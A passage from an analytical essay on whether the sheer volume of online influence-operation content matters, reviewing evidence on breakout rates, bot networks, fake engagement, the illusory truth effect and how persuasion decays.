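- **Two:** it spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community.
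- **Three:** it spreads to several communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** mainstream media outside the platforms report it uncritically.
- **Five:** celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Six:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

This list doesn't include the amount of content a campaign produces. A campaign's rating rises when someone outside it carries the content to people it couldn't reach before, so one senator sharing its content can raise the rating more than a million posts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI disrupted in May 2024 scored higher than a two. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three, despite its tiny following on X, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships"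 with other organisations.

The Breakout Scale shows when a story starts spreading through new channels, but it doesn't measure the size of the audience or the effect on it. A YouTube campaign could get millions of real views and stay near the bottom of the scale, while a story with a modest readership could reach Category Five because one famous person repeated it.

### Doppelgänger and its paymasters

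Leaked files from the company behind much of Doppelgänger suggest one reason sponsors keep paying for bulk content even if it reaches so few people.

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow firm that works for the Russian Presidential Administration. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the news site *The Insider*, draws on hacked correspondence between the two. The Presidential Administration set up the team in 2022 and oversaw hundreds of people, including designers, political strategists and Foreign Ministry staff who wrote fake Western news stories in several languages. Lyndell judges that they have had more failures than successes.

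One apparent success was a false story about "Zelensky's yacht", which the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published in late 2023. It also appeared in English on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by a former US Marine living in Russia. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted it. JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose their Social Security so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht.

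The agency collected the reposts in a folder for the Presidential Administration, entitled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It put the debunkings in the same folder. An article exposing the story as Russian propaganda therefore served as evidence of success, just like a repost by a believer. (Researchers usually attribute DC Weekly to a separate operation, Storm-1516, so the agency may also have been claiming somebody else's hit.)

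Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, had made this argument about an earlier leak of the agency's files. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Rid argued that the campaign got its biggest boost from anxious coverage in the West. The contractors had every reason to exaggerate their results, and they could show the people who paid them alarmed reports from Western governments, researchers and journalists as evidence of success. On this view, the agency's propaganda also misled the Kremlin.

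Rid's argument explains why output can keep growing without an audience. A contractor can always deliver more posts, and a thick folder of press cuttings looks like influence to an official who has no better measure. KGB officers were already counting articles before the internet. Dark Clark's heavy use of ChatGPT for internal reports is also consistent with Rid's argument, though a well-run operation would write reports too.

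But a contractor who exaggerates may still have had some effect. Hoyle and Šlerka would count the yacht story as a success, because two members of Congress brought an invented claim into the American debate about aid to Ukraine. It is much harder to say whether the story changed anyone's position on that aid.

### Does one hit justify thousands of failures?

Perhaps a campaign needs only one story to spread like the yacht story. If so, producing thousands of posts that nobody sees might be worthwhile, because each one is another chance at such a story.

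Suppose, purely for illustration, that each story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out to a large real audience. If the stories succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n stories breaks out is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Stories from the same campaign are unlikely to be independent, however. They share accounts, websites, writers and a style, and a platform may delete them all on the same afternoon. So suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the campaign has a working route to a real audience, in which case each story has a 1% chance of breaking out. Otherwise none of them can. A story picked at random still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the chance of at least one breakout is now

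0.1 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| Stories published | Average number of breakouts | Chance of at least one, independent | Chance of at least one, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

If stories succeed or fail independently, a campaign that publishes enough of them is almost certain to have at least one break out. When their outcomes are correlated, that chance never rises above 10%, and publishing more than a few hundred stories barely raises it. The average number of breakout stories is the same either way, but with correlated outcomes a few lucky campaigns get many and the rest get none.

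Even the calculation for independent stories assumes that each story's chance of a hit stays the same as output grows. If ten times as many stories compete for the same attention, and each one's chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 stories have the same 63% chance of producing at least one hit that 1,000 had before.

Real campaigns look closer to the correlated case. If every video had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out, an operation that uploaded 50,000 should expect about 50 breakouts, which is hard to reconcile with what Google found on Spamouflage's channels. Bogus Bylines repeatedly succeeded with its articles but had little success with its comments, so success seems to have depended on the route. With the invented numbers above, a sponsor would do better to divide the work among unrelated contractors. Ten contractors with 1,000 stories each would have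 about a 65% chance of at least one breakout between them, against 10% for a single contractor with 10,000.

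## What do bot networks and fake crowds add?

Thousands of fake accounts that follow only one another have no audience, but they may still help a campaign. If a platform promotes posts that get many reactions, fake likes and reposts could push a post into the feeds of real people. Those people may also take the likes and agreeing comments as a sign that many others share the opinion. *Detecting FIMI*, a paper on tools for detecting foreign information manipulation, says bots can have both effects.

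Bot networks and fake crowds could help a post reach more people. They could also make it look popular, which could make each view more persuasive even if reach stayed the same. Researchers have mostly studied reach by tracking what spread on Twitter, and apparent popularity through experiments.

### Do bots help stories spread?

Much of the case that bots matter comes from *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected 13.6 million tweets, posted between May 2016 and March 2017, that linked to 389,569 articles from 120 low-credibility websites. A program called Botometer scored how automated accounts looked from 0 to 1, and the researchers classed those above 0.5 as bots. In a random sample of accounts that had shared the articles, 6% were bots, but they had posted 31% of the tweets. On average, a bot posted about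 seven times as many tweets as a human.

Bots' large share of the tweets only measures how much they posted. The evidence on reach is that bots were especially common among the accounts that shared a story in its first few seconds, and that they tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. Humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots about as much as they retweeted other humans. Where bots tweeted more, humans also tweeted more, and the human total rose faster than the bot total.

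These patterns fit the idea that bots help stories start spreading, but they don't establish it. Shao and colleagues studied the timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories, so bots may have been just as early on stories that didn't spread. An account that automatically posts every new article from a website will always be among the first to share it, whether or not that helps the article spread. Bots may also share stories that people already like.

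*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers followed about 126,000 rumours that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017, and sorted them into true, false and mixed using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that posted it. They had excluded accounts that looked like bots from this analysis. When they put the bots back in, true and false stories both spread faster, by about the same amount, so they concluded that humans were responsible for the difference.

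This finding concerns the difference in spread between true and false stories, so it doesn't show that bots are unimportant. If bots doubled the spread of every story, they would explain none of that difference but would still help a propagandist. Shao and colleagues add that most of the articles they tracked had never been fact-checked, and that the other study did not consider bots resharing links that humans had posted first.

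In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) studied the 2018 Yellow Vests protests in France and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. They collected nearly all the tweets with relevant hashtags, from about 880,000 users in France and 630,000 in Catalonia. Their classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Fewer than 1% of accounts behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures.

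The researchers shuffled the labels among the accounts and recounted the retweets to see what chance alone would produce. Bots retweeted other accounts more than chance would predict, but they did not get a matching number of retweets in return. Verified accounts got the most retweets per account, even after adjusting for follower count. Bots did slightly better than ordinary humans.

An average per account can be misleading here, because a sponsor with thousands of accounts cares about the total. There were so many bots that together they produced more content and interacted with more people than the verified accounts did. Since then, X (formerly Twitter) has also begun selling its verification badge to subscribers, so a fake account can have one too.

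People also seem to respond to bots less than bots try to engage them. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites Twitter data in which 19% of interactions went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. The review still concludes that bots significantly influence public opinion and elections, but such counts can't support that conclusion.

These studies recorded who shared what, not how Twitter ranked posts, so they can't show whether fake engagement pushes a post up the feed. González-Bailón and De Domenico point out that bots may be more successful at manipulating rankings or hijacking hashtags than at getting retweets.

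### How do researchers know which accounts are bots?

Researchers usually don't know for certain which accounts are bots. The detection tool Botometer was trained on accounts that people had already labelled, using more than a thousand features such as when an account posts and whom it follows. In tests, it would rate a randomly chosen bot as more automated than a randomly chosen human 94% of the time. But even a good classifier can produce a poor list of bots if most accounts are human.

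Errors in bot detection can make a completely ineffective bot network look fairly successful. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a program flags 80% of the bots but also 10% of the humans. It will flag 4,000 bots and 9,500 humans, so about 70% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If humans get ten retweets each and bots get none, the flagged accounts will average about seven retweets.

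If a detection program mistakes well-disguised bots for humans, researchers will count the bots' influence as human and may overlook a successful network. Paid trolls are even harder to detect because they are human, so a program that looks for automation may miss a troll farm entirely.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a bot-detection tool, on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. Its scores varied over time, and even cautious thresholds misclassified both bots and humans. They conclude that most studies using the tool will unknowingly count many humans as bots and vice versa.

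This affects all three Twitter studies, though in different ways. Shao and colleagues may have counted some very active people as bots, although they tried several thresholds and found no correlation between an account's bot score and how much it posted. Vosoughi and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second detection program, which helps only if the two programs don't make the same mistakes. The protest study seems the most exposed because it labelled such a large share of accounts as bots, more than six times the share in the study of low-credibility articles. The events and classifiers differed, so nobody can say how much of that gap reflects a real difference in the number of bots.

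The number of bots a study finds also depends on how it defines them. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of a Chilean referendum, used strict criteria and found few bots where earlier reports had found more, but those few still dominated some of the communities through which information spread. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) attributes the field's seemingly irreconcilable findings partly to problems of method and definition like these, and partly to biases in how researchers cite one another.

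### Flooding and infiltration in a simulation

It would be unethical to release a bot army on real users to see what happens. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation*, simulated a platform instead. They took a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts and added about 500 fake ones. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares one of the 15 most recent messages in its feed. The probability that it picks message m is

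P(m) = (a_m × e_m × r_m) / Σ (a_j × e_j × r_j)

where a is the message's appeal, e is how often the accounts in the user's network have shared it, and r is how recent it is. The sum covers every message in the feed. Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, and everything the fake accounts post has a quality of zero. The researchers then measured how far the average quality of real users' feeds fell.

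Infiltration is the probability that a real user follows a given fake account. In flooding, fake accounts share the same message many times, which inflates e. The researchers could also make the fake messages more appealing.

| Infiltration | Other tactics | Average quality, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Each fake message shared 64 times | Just under 70% |
| 1% | Fake messages as appealing as possible | About 70% |
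| 10% | None | Less than 50% |
| 10% | Each fake message shared 64 times | 40% |
| 10% | Both | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, partly because flooding depends on it. In this model, fake accounts that no real user follows do no harm, however often they post. This matches what happened with Spamouflage, most of whose YouTube channels had no subscribers.

But 10% infiltration would be an extraordinary success, because with 500 fake accounts, the average user would be following 50 of them, alongside about 180 real accounts. The simulation also leaves out costs, so it can't show whether an operator should spend the next dollar on winning followers or on posting more.

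Targeting influential users was less harmful than picking up followers at random, because the fake messages piled up in the same feeds, where they competed with one another, and most other users saw fewer of them. On this view, the bots that kept mentioning famous people were using a poor tactic if their operators wanted the widest possible spread, but not necessarily if they needed one senator to repeat a story.

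The simulation's results depend on its assumptions. They make it plausible that followers matter more than posting volume on a platform where people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, but they can't show how large either effect is on X or TikTok. Truong and colleagues left out personalised recommendations, and many feeds now show users a lot of material from accounts they don't follow. Fake engagement might matter more on such a platform, and infiltration less. The average quality of a user's feed also doesn't show what that user believes.

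### Does looking popular make an opinion more convincing?

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether a single fake vote changes how people rate a comment. Over five months on a news site, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no fake vote. The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The fake down-votes had no lasting effect because other users offset them with extra up-votes.

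The site did not sort comments by score, so the fake vote can't have worked by moving a comment to a better position, and people were apparently reacting to the score itself. The herding showed up for comments on politics and some other topics, but not all. Clicking an arrow also takes very little effort, so people may do it without changing their minds.

Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle studied something closer to real propaganda in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021). Their subject was astroturfing, which means faking support so that a paid campaign looks like many independent people. In an experiment with 2,353 participants, pro-Russian astroturfing comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain. The researchers also tried three kinds of advance warning. Only the warning that rebutted the specific arguments in the comments helped,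 and its protection did not last. Because the comments contained arguments as well as signs of support, the apparent crowd may not have been what changed people's minds.

Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) that people often fail to give less weight to many voices that all rely on one source. Participants read several articles that reached the same conclusion, and were about equally confident in it whether the articles drew on separate primary sources or all cited the same one. But in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found that participants gave a genuine consensus more weight than a repeated source when it was clear that the separate sources were independent.

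The RAND paper's claim that many sources persuade better than one draws partly on a 1987 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty. In that experiment, the advantage of several sources disappeared when participants learned that the sources had worked together as a committee. So people can discount voices that aren't independent if they know about the connection. An astroturfing operation hides the connection, so readers don't know to discount the voices until somebody exposes the network.

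None of these experiments compared ten fake supporters with a thousand. If one vote can set off herding, the first few fake supporters may have most of the effect, and adding thousands more may achieve little. Alternatively, a crowd may have to be large before it looks like public opinion. The question matters more now that AI-run accounts could fabricate a grassroots consensus, as *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns.

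A fake majority might also silence people without persuading them. Sokolova, in *Bots On Russian Social Media*, compares the effect of Russian bots and trolls to the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are outnumbered stop speaking up, which makes the majority look even larger. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) found 3,634 automated accounts on Telegram channels in occupied parts of Ukraine, posting messages meant to foster gratitude and loyalty to Russia. Silencing residents may be part of the accounts' purpose, but their number alone isn't enough to tell whether any resident fell silent.

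Policymakers and journalists may also misjudge public opinion. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Dean Jackson in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that operators can target policymakers who mistake online conversation for what the public believes. Fake comments to regulators and fake product reviews exploit a similar mistake. After Twitter purged bot accounts in July 2018, a study of EU politicians found that the radical right had lost the most followers. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires*, which summarises that study, suggests that these politicians had benefited most from the bots, because the media used Twitter to judge popularity. The follower losses don't show how much extra coverage the bots had brought them.

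### Two disputes about bots in 2026

In August 2026, X announced that it had uncovered a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about American AI and energy policy. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) quotes X as saying that the way they did this "could manipulate a legitimate debate".

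X did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts got, or what the other 199,800 were doing. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, raised both questions. She reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience. In June, OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the same operation, and also found no evidence that the content had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts.

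Shortly before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The most successful tweet got 31,303 engagements.

Many Americans dislike data centres for reasons of their own, such as electricity prices and water use. DiResta complains that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and claiming that they manufactured the opposition, and compares this to how some on the left talked about "Russian bots" after 2016. If officials dismiss real opponents as Chinese bots, the network will have affected the debate even though hardly anyone read its posts, and it may have hurt the side it pretended to support.

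People jumped to a similar conclusion in October, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X claimed that supposedly Russian-run accounts supporting Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK had suddenly gone quiet. Six of the most widely shared posts got 6.3 million views between them. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claim largely to a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network, which had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart didn't measure social media accounts.

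Graphika then looked at the communities themselves. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

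This is good evidence that the strikes did not silence a large part of these communities, but weaker evidence about how many Russian accounts the communities contain. The number of posts varies so much from week to week that a network responsible for 5% of them could have vanished without making the total look unusual, although Graphika might have noticed if the network's accounts were among the heaviest posters. Accounts that don't depend on Yandex's data centres would have kept posting despite the strikes.

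## Does repeated exposure make a message more persuasive?

A campaign that reaches real people can use extra output to find new people or to show the message again to people who have already seen it. Paul and Matthews emphasize repetition. Psychologists have strong evidence that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but they have also found that each repetition adds less than the one before. There is less evidence on political attitudes and votes, and most of the effects there are small.

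### Why repeated statements seem truer

Researchers have studied the illusory truth effect since the 1970s. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which participants judged statements such as the claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the participants judged lists that mixed old statements with new ones, and they rated the old statements as more valid, whether or not those statements were true.

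The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information. A statement takes less effort to read the second time. In everyday life, true statements are often easier to process, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from repetition. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites supporting experiments that involved no repetition, in which people rated statements as truer if they read them in a clear font or heard them in speech that was easy to understand.

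Another explanation, referential theory, is that a statement connects several ideas in memory, and repeating it strengthens those connections, so it seems more coherent the next time. Some psychologists add that the repetitions have to agree in meaning. If so, a campaign that makes contradictory claims, as Russia's did about Flight 17, loses part of the benefit of repetition.

Believing repeated claims may also be a sensible habit. The theoretical paper *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that this habit makes beliefs more accurate when the source is credible, though it sometimes leads to errors. The habit seems much less useful against a propagandist, who repeats falsehoods on purpose.

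Repetition can affect how widely a message spreads as well as whether people believe it. *The illusory truth effect*, a research review by Udry and Barber (2024), notes that people are more willing to share news headlines they have seen before. Showing someone a message a second time could therefore bring it new readers, even if it barely changes what that person believes.

### How large is the effect?

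*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Ye and colleagues saw signs of this in their own data too, where small studies reported suspiciously large effects. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

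The effect varied a lot with the material and with what people did when they first saw it:

| Condition | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| People simply read or heard the statement the first time | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People judged whether it was true the first time | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
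| The repetition used different words with the same meaning | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| People gave their rating more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| Something indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These are separate averages, and the studies behind them differ in other ways too. The figure for reworded statements is based on only 16 results and did not differ reliably from the figure for exact repetition. Still, it suggests that a campaign can benefit from repetition without posting identical text, which would make the campaign easy for investigators to find.

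The result for headlines is probably the most relevant to propaganda, and it is less than half the size of the result for trivia. Ye and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Experimenters usually pick trivia that people can't judge from their own knowledge, but they choose headlines less systematically. The look of a social media post may also put readers on their guard. On the other hand, the effect is larger when people read passively, and people scrolling through a feed rarely stop to ask whether each item is true. Asking people to judge whether an item is true when they first see it seems to protect them for only about two days.

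General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no detectable difference. Specific information about a statement reversed the usual effect of repetition on average, so that people rated repeated falsehoods as less true than new ones. Telling participants after the first session which statements were false had the largest effect, although only seven results cover this. Simple labels had no reliable effect. Similarly, in the astroturfing experiment by Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, only the warning that rebutted the specific arguments helped.

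Nearly all of this research uses a design that may exaggerate the effect of repetition. In 361 of the 366 results, the same person rated both repeated and new statements, so the repeated ones could stand out as unusually easy to process. If the effect depends on that contrast, repetition might make a claim less persuasive to someone whose whole feed consists of familiar propaganda than it did in these studies. The five results that compared separate groups average 0.17, but their confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the contrast matters.

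### What happens after the first few exposures?

Most of these studies repeated a statement only once or twice, so they can't show the effect of many repetitions. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments that used many more. Online participants saw trivia statements for four seconds at a time, in random order, and rated how interesting each one was. A week later they rated the same statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The final analysis included 51 participants in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

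| Times seen in the first session | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but ever more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. But the differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not statistically significant, so the ratings may have stopped rising. Either way, a sponsor who pays for an eighteenth exposure gains little from it.

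Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, tested repetition in daily life rather than in an hour of trivia at a computer. They sent people five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a true or false trivia statement to rate for interest. On day 16, 435 people rated the truth of ten key statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Counting that final survey, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

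Ratings again rose logarithmically with repetition, by the same amount for true and false statements. Sixteen views raised a statement's rating by about 0.7 points compared with one view. People still rated the false statements 0.93 points lower than the true ones on average, so repetition did not eliminate their sense of what was true. Spacing the repetitions further apart instead of showing them on consecutive days made no detectable difference, but the consecutive repetitions were also more recent, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing.

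Fazio and colleagues then tried to explain the shape of the curve with a computer model of memory. The model stores an incomplete copy of a statement at every exposure. To rate a statement's truth, it compares the statement with all the stored copies and gives it a higher rating if it is more familiar than the other statements. The model did not reproduce the observed curve when every exposure left an equally good copy, but it did when the researchers assumed that people store less of a statement each time they see it again, perhaps because they stop paying attention. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, but if this one is right, people take in very little of the message at many later exposures.

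In an older experiment, Arkes and colleagues found no reliable gain after the second exposure. Participants rated the truth of the statements every time they saw them, which may have weakened the effect of repetition.

### New people or more repetition?

The curve from the text message experiment can illustrate what a campaign gains from each further exposure. The estimated rating is

rating = constant + 0.251 × ln(v)

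where v is the number of times someone has seen the statement, including the time they judge it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from one view to two adds 0.251 × ln(2/1), or 0.174 points. Going from 20 views to 21 adds 0.251 × ln(21/20), or 0.012 points. The early view is worth about 14 times as much as the late one. Every doubling adds the same 0.174 points, so a person who has seen the statement 20 times would need 20 more views to gain as much as a newcomer gets from a single earlier exposure.

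Suppose a campaign aimed at a million people can pay for a million exposures in total:

| People reached | Exposures each, before they judge | Gain per person reached | Average gain across the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |
| 200,000 | 5 | 0.45 points | 0.09 points |
| 50,000 | 20 | 0.76 points | 0.04 points |

Reaching everyone once produces more than four times the average gain of reaching 50,000 people 20 times each. This is only an illustration, because it applies a curve for dull trivia to propaganda and extends that curve past 16 views, the most anyone has tested.

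The best choice also depends on prices and on what the sponsor wants. If a newcomer costs 20 times as much to reach as an existing follower, a follower's twenty-first view is the better buy. Followers are cheap to reach again, which may be why campaigns repeat themselves to the same small audience. A sponsor may also want people to act on a claim, for example by joining a protest. If people do so only once their rating of the claim has risen by half a point, showing it once to a million people would produce no protesters, while showing it 20 times to 50,000 people could produce a crowd.

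We also have to distinguish how often a claim is made from how often each person hears it. Hassan and Barber apply their results to Donald Trump's false claim, which he made 86 times, that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun. They suggest that each repetition made the claim seem a little truer, but most Americans probably heard it far fewer than 86 times. A claim's first appearance on a new channel may increase belief more than its fiftieth on an old one, because it reaches people who have heard the claim rarely or never, and early exposures have the largest effect.

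### When repetition stops working or backfires

Propaganda often has an obvious author with an agenda, unlike a trivia statement. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback that Hassan and Barber discuss, participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed both to make the claim more believable and to make readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which led them to trust the speaker less and resist the claim.

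This may give astroturfing an advantage over one person repeating a message. Readers may notice that a claim is being pushed when they hear it seven times from the same man, but may not notice when they hear it from seven apparent strangers. The experiment had only one speaker, so it didn't test this.

Advertisers call the point at which repetition stops helping "wear-out". A meta-analysis of advertising research found that attitudes improved up to about ten exposures and then got worse. In studies that repeatedly showed people unfamiliar things, such as new shapes or words, liking rose until about 62 exposures and then fell. These findings suggest that a feed full of the same slogan can eventually put people off, but the studies used different materials and measured different outcomes, so they don't establish a safe maximum for propaganda.

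Repetition may never make a message more persuasive to a hostile audience. In the climate experiment, repeated messages reduced support among people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority. According to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, these people also found the messages harder to understand the more often they saw them, while people with a favourable view found them easier. This counts against a simple fluency account, in which repetition should make a message easier for everyone to understand. Perhaps people who dislike a message stop reading it properly or argue with it instead.

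Repetition can make absurd claims slightly more believable. In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) showed 232 people statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times, then asked them to rate these and new statements from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The average was −41.2 for repeated statements and −43.6 for new ones, so people still thought the repeated statements were false.

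In the same experiment, 28% of participants rated the repeated statements as less true than the new ones. The researchers suggest that some people are less prone to the effect than others. That may be right, but each person rated only eight repeated and eight new statements, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower. On average, this group rated the repeated statements significantly lower, but that doesn't show that its members are less prone to the effect, because the researchers formed the group by picking everyone who rated the repeated statements lower.

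### Decay and accumulation

Believing a statement is different from supporting a policy or a candidate. People rarely encounter anything that challenges a belief about elephants, but other news, arguments with friends and old loyalties can weaken a message's effect on political attitudes. The effect of volume therefore depends on how quickly the effect of one message fades (decay) and whether the effects of several messages add up (accumulation).

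The two are connected. Imagine that a person sees one message a week, that each message shifts their opinion by one point, and that a share s of any shift survives until the following week. Just after the nth message, the total shift is

1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹

which gets closer and closer to 1 / (1 − s). If half of the effect survives each week, the total is already 1.94 points after five messages and can never exceed 2. A further year of messages would only keep it there, and most of it would disappear within a few weeks of the campaign stopping. If 90% survives, the same weekly message can eventually move opinion by 10 points. So a long campaign can have a large effect even if each message does little, but only if the effects last.

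Persuasive effects faded at different rates in different studies. Baum and colleagues review earlier work in which the effect of newspaper opinion pieces fell by about half in ten days and then held steady for up to a month. Studies of campaign advertising, crime and climate change mostly found faster decay, with only a small effect remaining. Even a small lasting effect could add up over many messages. Baum and colleagues also note that recent work has mostly failed to find the sleeper effect, the delayed gain in persuasion that Paul and Matthews used to explain why dubious sources might succeed.

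Three experiments tested whether a single item of partisan news still had an effect about a week later. In the marijuana experiment, the conservative shift from the Fox News article persisted a week later and was 0.217 standard deviations in the third survey, a week after that. However, participants had chosen a second article to read in the meantime, so this result doesn't cleanly measure how the effect of one article fades.

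The other two experiments had no second article. They asked people which of nine technology companies the government should break up:

| Item | Change in number of companies, same day | Change about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles, in favour of break-ups | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News articles, against break-ups | −0.21 | near zero |
| MSNBC video, in favour of break-ups | +0.49 | +0.23 |
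| Fox News video, against break-ups | −0.31 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The effect of the MSNBC articles lasted, the effect of the Fox articles disappeared, and the effects of both videos shrank by half or more. On a broader measure of attitudes to technology companies, none of the effects was statistically significant after a week. Some effects of a short item can last a week, but these results are too mixed to assume that they usually do.

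It is harder to study how the effects of messages accumulate than how they fade. In an earlier two-stage experiment, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky found that a second partisan article had an additional effect, though a smaller one than the first. Other researchers found no additional effect from a second exposure. The marijuana experiment was too small to settle the question.

Such a study has to measure how much a second dose adds to an effect that is already small. Baum and colleagues estimated that a simplified follow-up would need about 11,000 people, assuming that the second article adds as much as the first. If it adds only half as much, which is more in line with the curves for truth ratings, the study needs about four times as many people, or some 44,000, because the required sample grows with the square of the required precision. Testing a third or a tenth dose would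 take an impractically large sample, so nobody has good experimental evidence on how political persuasion builds up over many separate messages. Observational studies do connect regular viewing of partisan television with changes in attitudes and votes.

### Heavy doses in real elections

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing very heavy exposure with none. The American pollster Mark Mellman complained that typical field experiments are like giving one group a single potato chip and then checking whether its health has changed. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied more sustained exposure in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

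In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed the ads at moderate voters who knew little about politics. Before the campaign, it randomly set aside a group of voters who would not receive its ads. Researchers later looked up whether people had voted, comparing 1,711,547 people in the target group with 287,735 in the group without ads.

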